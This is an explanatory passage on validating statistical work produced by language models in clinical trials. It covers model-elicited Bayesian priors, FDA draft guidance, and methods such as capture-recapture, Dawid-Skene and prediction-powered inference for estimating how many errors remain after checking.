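In Zou and Liu's tests, the fair comparison was with the best conventional prior, which was centred on zero and had a width that could adapt to the data. Compared with that prior, Gemini's priors reduced prediction error on the New York data by 5.8% with 20 observations and 2.2% with 50, but had no advantage by 100. The gains were marginal on two other benchmarks, and on a fourth, Gemini's priors gave a higher average error than the conventional prior.

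They then chose 18 further problems by a fixed rule. Gemini's priors improved predictions by 1.7% to 7.4% on six problems, made them 8.8% to 57% worse on four, and made little difference on the other eight. Two of the four problems where predictions got worse used artificial datasets whose descriptions did not match how the data were generated. On breast cancer data with 20 observations, Claude's prior improved the predictions and Gemini's made them worse. None of these problems was a clinical trial.

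Arai and colleagues make a much bolder claim, that priors from a language model could let trials recruit fewer patients. They used adverse events among 468 patients in the control arm of the prostate cancer trial and scored each prior by its held-out predictive density. The score was −4.093 with Llama's prior and 80% of the training data, and −4.103 with a prior from an earlier meta-analysis and all of it. They conclude that, with the language model's prior, the trial could have recruited about 66 fewer patients out of 328.

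The evidence for this is weak. The scores differ by only 0.010, but they varied between repetitions with an SD of more than 0.1. The comparison also lacks a score for the conventional prior with 80% of the data. With Llama's prior, the score was −4.094 on all the data and −4.093 on 80%, so adding the last fifth of the patients made almost no difference. The same may be true with the conventional prior, in which case the saving would not come from the language model.

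Arai and colleagues also chose this version of the prior because it had the best score of 12 combinations of model, prompt and temperature on the same dataset. In their table, five of the model-written priors beat the conventional one, one tied and six were worse, although they write that all of them beat it. Naming the disease in the prompt did not consistently help. Since the data contain no treated patients, the experiment measures how well a model predicts side effects at a new hospital, not how many patients a trial needs to show that a drug works.

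### Making a wrong prior less harmful

If a model's centre is often useful but its width is not, one option is to keep the centre and let the data set the width. The software tries different widths and picks the one that makes the observed data most probable. For a single coefficient, the answer is:

prior variance = (data estimate − prior mean)² − standard error²

A negative difference counts as zero. For the optimistic prior in the pancreatic cancer trial, the subtraction gives a variance of 0.313 − 0.021 = 0.292, so the prior's SD grows from 0.145 to 0.54. The prior then carries as much information as about 14 deaths instead of 190, and the posterior HR is 0.67, with an interval from 0.51 to 0.89.

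The method is a poor choice for a single treatment effect. If the data had fallen within one standard error of 0.40, the formula would have set the variance to zero and treated 0.40 as certain. The method makes more sense for a regression in which several coefficients share one width, as in Zou and Liu's experiments. When they drew the true coefficients at random, so that Claude's prior was bound to be wrong, the method cut the resulting harm to about a quarter of its original size, but only when measured against one particular conventional prior. Where the model's centre was good, its own widths did slightly better than those set by the data.

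A robust mixture prior suits a single treatment effect better. It combines the informative prior with a vague one, using weights the team fixes in advance. Bayes' rule then multiplies each weight by the probability density of the data estimate under that component and rescales the weights to sum to one.

Suppose the team gives the optimistic prior a weight of 80% and gives the remaining 20% to a vague prior centred on an HR of 1 with an SD of 1. The density of the trial's estimate is 0.047 under the optimistic prior and 0.371 under the vague one. Multiplying each weight by its density gives 0.037 and 0.074, so the optimistic prior's weight drops from 80% to about 33%. The posterior is centred on about 0.64, with an interval from 0.46 to 0.91. If the trial had found an HR of 0.40, the optimistic prior's weight would have risen to 97%, and the posterior would have used nearly all of that prior's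 information.

In Zou and Liu's stress test, using a mixture prior halved the harm that remained after the prior's width was set from the data. In 40 comparisons on external datasets, the mixture's error was at most 7.5% higher than that of the best available choice. A rule that either fully accepted or rejected the prior was up to 13.9% worse, because it sometimes accepted a harmful prior. The mixture still depends on its starting weights. If its vague component is too wide, it spreads its probability over absurd values, and almost any informative prior will outweigh it.

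### What the FDA asks of a prior

The FDA's January 2026 draft guidance on Bayesian trials is a useful standard for judging a prior, although its recommendations are not binding and the FDA labels it "not for implementation". It was still a draft in August, according to *FDA Schedules Bayesian Guidance Webinar For Regulatory Teams* (Singh Deo, 2026).

Sponsors should specify and justify the full prior in the protocol. The FDA expects more justification for an informative prior, including why the trial needs outside information and how relevant that information is. Sponsors should review all the relevant evidence, including evidence against the drug, describe each source used or excluded, and show that they did not pick only the favourable ones. The list of possible sources in the FDA's draft guidance includes earlier trials, real-world data and expert consensus, but not language models.

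A chatbot's answer on its own would have trouble meeting these requirements, because nobody can inspect the evidence behind it or tell what it left out. A team could use a model to find earlier trials and draft a prior, then check the trials and build the final prior from them. The team should save the prompt, the model's version and every answer, since asking ten times and keeping the most favourable answer is also selection.

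The draft recommends simulating the trial under different degrees of conflict between prior and data, and describes several ways to discount outside evidence. A power prior gives each outside patient a fixed fraction of a trial patient's weight. A factor of 0.25, for example, would reduce a prior worth 190 deaths to about 48. The fraction stays the same whatever the trial finds, whereas a mixture prior borrows less from the outside evidence when the trial data disagree with it.

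Discounting matters when a trial in children borrows from adult trials. If a sponsor used the adult results as the prior without any discount, the adult data alone would usually meet the criteria for success, and the children's results would have little effect on the conclusion. Borrowing can be legitimate when the evidence is closely related. For example, the main analysis of Rebyota, a treatment for recurrent *C. difficile* infection that the FDA approved in 2022, included data from an earlier placebo-controlled trial of the same product.

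The FDA's draft guidance advises against using the false positive rate to measure how much a prior contributes. That rate assumes the drug has no effect, which contradicts a prior based on evidence that it does, and a mixture prior will borrow little in trials where the drug has no effect. The FDA prefers the prior effective sample size and the estimate the prior would give without any data. After the trial, the report should assess the conflict between the prior and the data and show the posterior under other reasonable priors, with different amounts of borrowing.

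## Estimating how many errors remain

Every check described so far misses some errors, so whoever signs off the analysis needs some idea of how many remain. Software engineers have worked on this problem since the 1970s. One of their main methods comes from biologists, who use it to estimate the size of wild animal populations.

### Capture-recapture

A biologist catches some deer, marks them, releases them and later catches a second group. If half of the second group have marks, the first catch was probably about half of the herd. Lists of errors can work the same way. Suppose two reviewers separately read the same script. The first finds 12 errors, the second finds 10, and 6 errors are on both lists. The second reviewer found 6 of the first reviewer's 12, which suggests that they find about half of all errors. Their own 10 would then be half of the total:

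total errors ≈ 12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20

Together the reviewers found 16 different errors (12 + 10 − 6), so about 4 of the estimated 20 remain unseen. The estimated total depends heavily on how many errors both reviewers found. It would have been 15 if they had found 8 in common, and 30 if they had found 4.

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) explains the conditions behind the formula. The two reviewers must work independently on the same version. One may be better at finding errors than the other, but each must be as likely to find one error as any other.

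Real errors rarely meet that last condition. Suppose the script contains 40 errors, 10 easy to find and 30 hard. The first reviewer finds 8 easy errors and 4 hard ones, and the second finds 7 and 3. On average they will have 5.6 easy errors in common (10 × 0.8 × 0.7) and 0.4 hard ones, or 6 in total. The counts are again 12, 10 and 6, so the formula again gives 20, but 24 errors remain unseen instead of 4. The overlap consists almost entirely of easy errors, which makes the reviewers look much more thorough than they are.

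The estimate can also be too high. A clinician and a programmer who look for different things will find few of the same errors, even if together they miss very few. The method therefore suits only reviews in which both people check the same claims for the same kinds of error.

Briand and colleagues tested several versions of the method on software requirements documents that professionals at a NASA centre had inspected. Each document had 15 to 29 known errors. They formed every possible group of two to six inspectors and compared the estimates with the true totals. Most estimates were too low. With fewer than four inspectors, no version met their standard, which required the typical estimate to be within 20% of the true total and allowed no wild overestimates. One estimate from three inspectors was 15 times the true number.

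They recommend a version called the jackknife, which allows some errors to be harder to find than others. In its simplest form, with k reviewers, it is:

total errors ≈ errors found + (k − 1) ÷ k × errors that only one reviewer found

If four reviewers find 18 errors, and 8 of these are on only one list, the jackknife estimate of the total is 18 + 0.75 × 8 = 24. With three inspectors, the jackknife was typically 27% too low, so it would have estimated a true total of 20 as about 15. Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, in *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, found that most evaluations also recommended the jackknife. *Evaluation of capture-recapture models* used errors that arose naturally in a student project. Its estimates were too low after one inspection and too high after two, but they still helped to show whether a document needed another inspection.

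Few clinical teams have four reviewers for one script, and a script may contain only a handful of serious errors, so the method will usually be least reliable where a team most wants to use it. A high estimate is a good reason to review the script again, but a low estimate isn't enough to justify stopping.

### Planting errors to measure a check

A more direct approach is to plant errors, as in the BMJ experiments, and use the share that reviewers find to estimate how many real errors they missed. Suppose the organiser plants 10 errors in a script, and the reviewers find 7 of them along with 14 real errors. If they find real errors at the same rate as planted ones, the script contained 14 ÷ 0.7 = 20 real errors, and 6 remain.

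Ten planted errors give only a rough estimate. Finding 7 of 10 is consistent with a true detection rate of about 35% to 93%, so the total could be between 15 and 40. If the reviewers had found 21 of 30 planted errors, the range for the total would be about 16 to 28.

Briand and colleagues trace this idea to Mills, a software engineer who proposed it in 1972. They cite an objection that planted errors are much easier to find than natural ones. If so, the method overestimates the detection rate and underestimates how many errors remain. A team can reduce this problem by planting mistakes that language models have made, such as GPT-4o's sample size formula that omitted the share of patients in each arm, or the strict inequality that excluded 184 eyes. The team should calculate a separate detection rate for each type of error, as it would when validating a model reviewer.

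### Estimating reviewers' error rates from their verdicts

Some statistical methods can estimate reviewers' error rates without planted errors or a reference answer. Doctors face a similar problem when they have two diagnostic tests and no certain way to know who is ill. Dobler and colleagues gave ChatGPT this diagnostic problem.

Suppose two reviewers accept or reject the same 1,000 outputs. There are five unknowns: the share of outputs that are faulty, and a miss rate and a false alarm rate for each reviewer. The verdicts fill a table with four cells, but the cells have to add up to 1,000, so the table supplies only three independent numbers. Many different combinations of the five unknowns will fit it equally well. Statisticians call such quantities unidentifiable, because even unlimited data of this kind could not reveal their values. (Capture-recapture needs only two reviewers because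 it assumes that there are no false alarms, which leaves three unknowns.)

The Hui–Walter method solves this by adding a second batch of outputs with a different share of faults, perhaps from an older language model. The second batch's table adds three numbers and only one unknown, the share of faults in that batch, making six numbers for six unknowns. But the reviewers' error rates have to be the same for both batches. If the newer model's mistakes are subtler, reviewers will miss more of them and the estimates will be wrong.

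The Dawid–Skene method uses one batch and at least three reviewers. Three reviewers can produce eight patterns of verdicts, which supply seven numbers for seven unknowns. The calculation has four steps:

1. Take the majority verdict on each output as a first guess at the truth.
2. Estimate each reviewer's miss rate and false alarm rate against that guess.
3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability that each output is faulty, which gives more weight to the more reliable reviewers.
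4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the rates stop changing.

Both methods require reviewers who do better than chance. Otherwise, an estimate that swapped the labels "faulty" and "correct" throughout would fit the reviews just as well. In their standard forms, both methods also require reviewers to make mistakes independently. Among faulty outputs, one reviewer's miss must not make another's more likely, and among correct outputs, one reviewer's false alarm must not make another's more likely.

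Language models often break this last requirement. Suppose three of them review 1,000 outputs, of which 300 are faulty. None of the three can recognise the fault in 100 of these. Each independently catches 80% of the other 200, and none raises a false alarm. Their verdicts will look the same as if only 200 outputs were faulty. The Dawid–Skene method would therefore put each reviewer's miss rate at 20%, when it is 47%. It would also imply that about 2 faulty outputs had passed all three reviewers, when about 102 had.

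The method can also give the highest error rate to the wrong reviewer. If two reviewers are closely related models and the third is a statistician, the models may outvote the statistician whenever they share a mistake, and the statistician may then appear to be the least accurate. With more reviewers, an analyst can allow for some shared mistakes, but never for faults that every reviewer accepts. Finding those faults requires someone from outside the group to examine a random sample of the outputs that every reviewer accepted.

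### What a clean audit can rule out

Suppose an expert audits 60 randomly chosen outputs and finds no faults. If 5% of all the outputs were faulty, the chance of drawing 60 good ones would still be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. The audit therefore makes a rate above 5% unlikely, but it can't rule out one of 3% or 4%. The general formula is called the rule of three:

highest plausible fault rate (95% confidence) ≈ 3 ÷ number of outputs audited

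The rule assumes that the expert notices every fault. If the expert notices only 60% of them, auditing 60 outputs is equivalent to a perfect audit of 36, and the limit rises from 5% to about 8%. The limit is also about 8% if an expert who misses nothing finds one fault in the 60 outputs. Correcting that fault does not bring the limit back to 5%, because finding it showed that such faults occur.

These limits apply to a large set of outputs, such as the hundreds of tables in a long trial report. A low error rate across the set matters little if the main hazard ratio is wrong, so the team should check that number directly instead of relying on a random sample to include it.

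### Correcting a model's scores with a few expert ones

When an audit does find faults, a team may want to know how common they are across thousands of outputs. A model reviewer can score them all, but its scores may be biased. Experts are more reliable, but they can score only a few. Prediction-powered inference combines the two:

estimated fault rate = model's rate on all outputs + (experts' rate − model's rate on the outputs that experts also scored)

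Suppose a language model reviews 10,000 outputs and marks 20% as faulty. Experts review a random 200 of them and find 50 faulty (25%). On the same 200, the model marked 36 as faulty (18%), because it missed 18 faults and raised 4 false alarms. The model's rate is 7 percentage points too low in the sample, so the corrected estimate for all 10,000 is 20% plus 7 points, or 27%.

The standard error of this estimate is about 2.3 percentage points, compared with 3.1 for the experts' 200 scores alone. Without the model, experts would have to score nearly 350 outputs to get the same precision. The gain in precision comes from agreement between the model and the experts, so it disappears if the model is a poor reviewer. Even then, the estimate is unbiased as long as the experts are right and the sample is random.

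### Combining two checks

Most teams use more than one check, and they need to know how many errors get past all of them. Suppose a language model produces 1,000 outputs, of which 300 are faulty. Expert review catches 60% of the faulty outputs, known-answer tests catch 50%, and neither flags a correct output. Review alone would let through 120 faulty outputs along with the 700 correct ones, so 14.6% of the accepted outputs (120 of 820) would be faulty.

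If the two checks miss faults independently, the tests catch half of the 120 faulty outputs that review missed, which leaves 60 among 760, or 7.9%. But the tests may catch only faults that review also catches, in which case all 120 would remain.

| Checks | Faulty outputs that pass | Share of passing outputs that are faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Review alone | 120 | 14.6% |
| Both, if the tests catch only faults that review also catches | 120 | 14.6% |
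| Both, if they miss faults independently | 60 | 7.9% |
| Both, if the tests catch every fault that review misses | 0 | 0% |

The detection rates of 60% and 50% are the same throughout, so a team cannot tell from them which of the last three rows applies. It can find out by running both checks on the same planted errors. For example, review might miss 20 of 50 planted errors and the tests might miss 25. If the checks were independent, both would miss about 10 of the same errors. If both miss 17 (34%) instead, then about 102 of the 300 real faults would pass, and 12.7% of the accepted outputs would be faulty.

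A check that catches fewer faults overall can therefore be the better one to add. Suppose a second reviewer with the same training as the first also catches 60% of all faults, but only 10% of those the first reviewer missed. Adding this reviewer lowers the share of faulty outputs from 14.6% to 13.4%. If a row count catches only 30% of all faults, but also 30% of those the first reviewer missed, adding it instead lowers the share to 10.7%.

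Checks work better together when they fail for different reasons. A row count can catch a duplicated record that a programmer overlooks, but it can't show whether patients who switched drugs should stay in the analysis. Two reviews by related language models probably add much less, since both may miss the same errors. A wrong specification is the hardest error to catch because code review, known-answer tests and double programming all rely on the specification being correct, so at least one check has to start from the clinical question.

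### Deciding when to stop

Even 7.9% may be far too high. If each accepted output has a 7.9% chance of being faulty and the faults are independent, someone who relies on ten of them has a 56% chance of relying on at least one faulty output. How much further to reduce the error rate depends on the consequences of a faulty output.

The FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) offers a framework for this decision. It covers AI that produces information about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality, and it has seven steps:

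1. Define the question.
2. Define the model's role in answering it, and what other evidence there will be.
3. Assess the risk.
4. Plan how to show that the model's output is credible.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for its role.

The risk in step 3 depends on how much the answer relies on the model (its influence) and how serious a wrong decision would be (its consequence). In one of the FDA's examples, an AI model alone determines which trial participants can go home after a dose of a drug with a life-threatening side effect. Influence and consequence are both high, so the risk is high. In another, a model checks how full vials of an injectable drug are, but the manufacturer also measures a sample from every batch. A wrong decision would still be serious, but the decision relies less on the model, so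 the risk is medium.

The amount of checking should match the risk. The FDA's draft leaves the details to the sponsor and the agency. For the pancreatic cancer trial, a team might decide as follows.

| What the language model does | Influence | Consequence | Risk | Possible checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the only program for the main HR | High | High | High | Line-by-line review, known-answer tests, and a second program by a person |
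| Writes a second program to compare with a person's | Low | High | Medium | Known-answer tests, and an explanation for every difference |
| Draws an exploratory graph that will not affect any decision | High | Low | Medium | A clean rerun, row counts and a check of the labels |
| Suggests titles for the tables | Low | Low | Low | One reading by the person who uses them |

If the evidence falls short in step 7, the sponsor can add other evidence, such as a second program written by a person, so that less depends on the model. The other options are to test the model more rigorously, introduce controls, change the approach, or restrict or abandon that use of the model. The draft also recommends that when a person works with the model, the two be evaluated together. For model-written analyses, the relevant error rate is therefore the rate after human review.

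Much of the framework concerns models that a company trains on its own data, so a team using a general chatbot would have to adapt it. The framework excludes uses such as drafting a submission, as long as they do not affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of a study's results. That exclusion does not apply to code that calculates a hazard ratio, because errors in the code would make the results less reliable.

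The framework is still a nonbinding draft. The FDA describes it as a draft on its *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* page and lists no final version in *Newly Added Guidance Documents* between January 12 and October 20, 2026. In July, Bilodeau (2026) reported in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* that the departures of the commissioner and the chief AI officer had made the pace of the agency's AI plans uncertain. A final version may use different terms, since the FDA (2026) now calls AI "super intelligence" under an executive order.

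A team should set its stopping and acceptance rules before checking begins. For the main hazard ratio, the stopping rule might require that two separately written programs agree, that the known-answer tests pass, and that no serious error remains open. For the other tables, it might require that an audit of a random sample of 60 finds no faults. If the audit does find a fault, the team should look for the same fault in all the tables, correct it, and then audit a new random sample.

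### What to put in the report

The FDA's draft asks for a credibility assessment report that describes the results and any departures from the plan. A report on the checking of a model-written analysis should let a reader judge both what the team did and what it could have missed. It should contain:

- the clinical question, the language model's role, and the other evidence behind the answer;
- the specification, acceptance rules and stopping rule, with their dates and any later changes;
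- the versions of the language model, prompts, script and data;
- who or what carried out each check, and how many outputs it covered;
- every fault found, including those the team corrected, and how it was resolved;
- the detection rate of each check, with the number of planted errors behind it and a confidence interval;
- an estimate of the errors that remain, with its assumptions;
- the kinds of error that none of the checks could have found;
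- the name of the person who decided to stop, and the reason.

The estimate should be specific enough for someone to disagree with it. A regulator learns almost nothing from "The tables were thoroughly checked." A more useful statement would be "A statistician who had not worked on the trial audited 60 of the 400 tables, chosen at random, and found no faults. Up to about 5% of the tables, or 20, could still be wrong, and more if the statistician missed any faults. The audit did not test whether the specification suits the clinical question."
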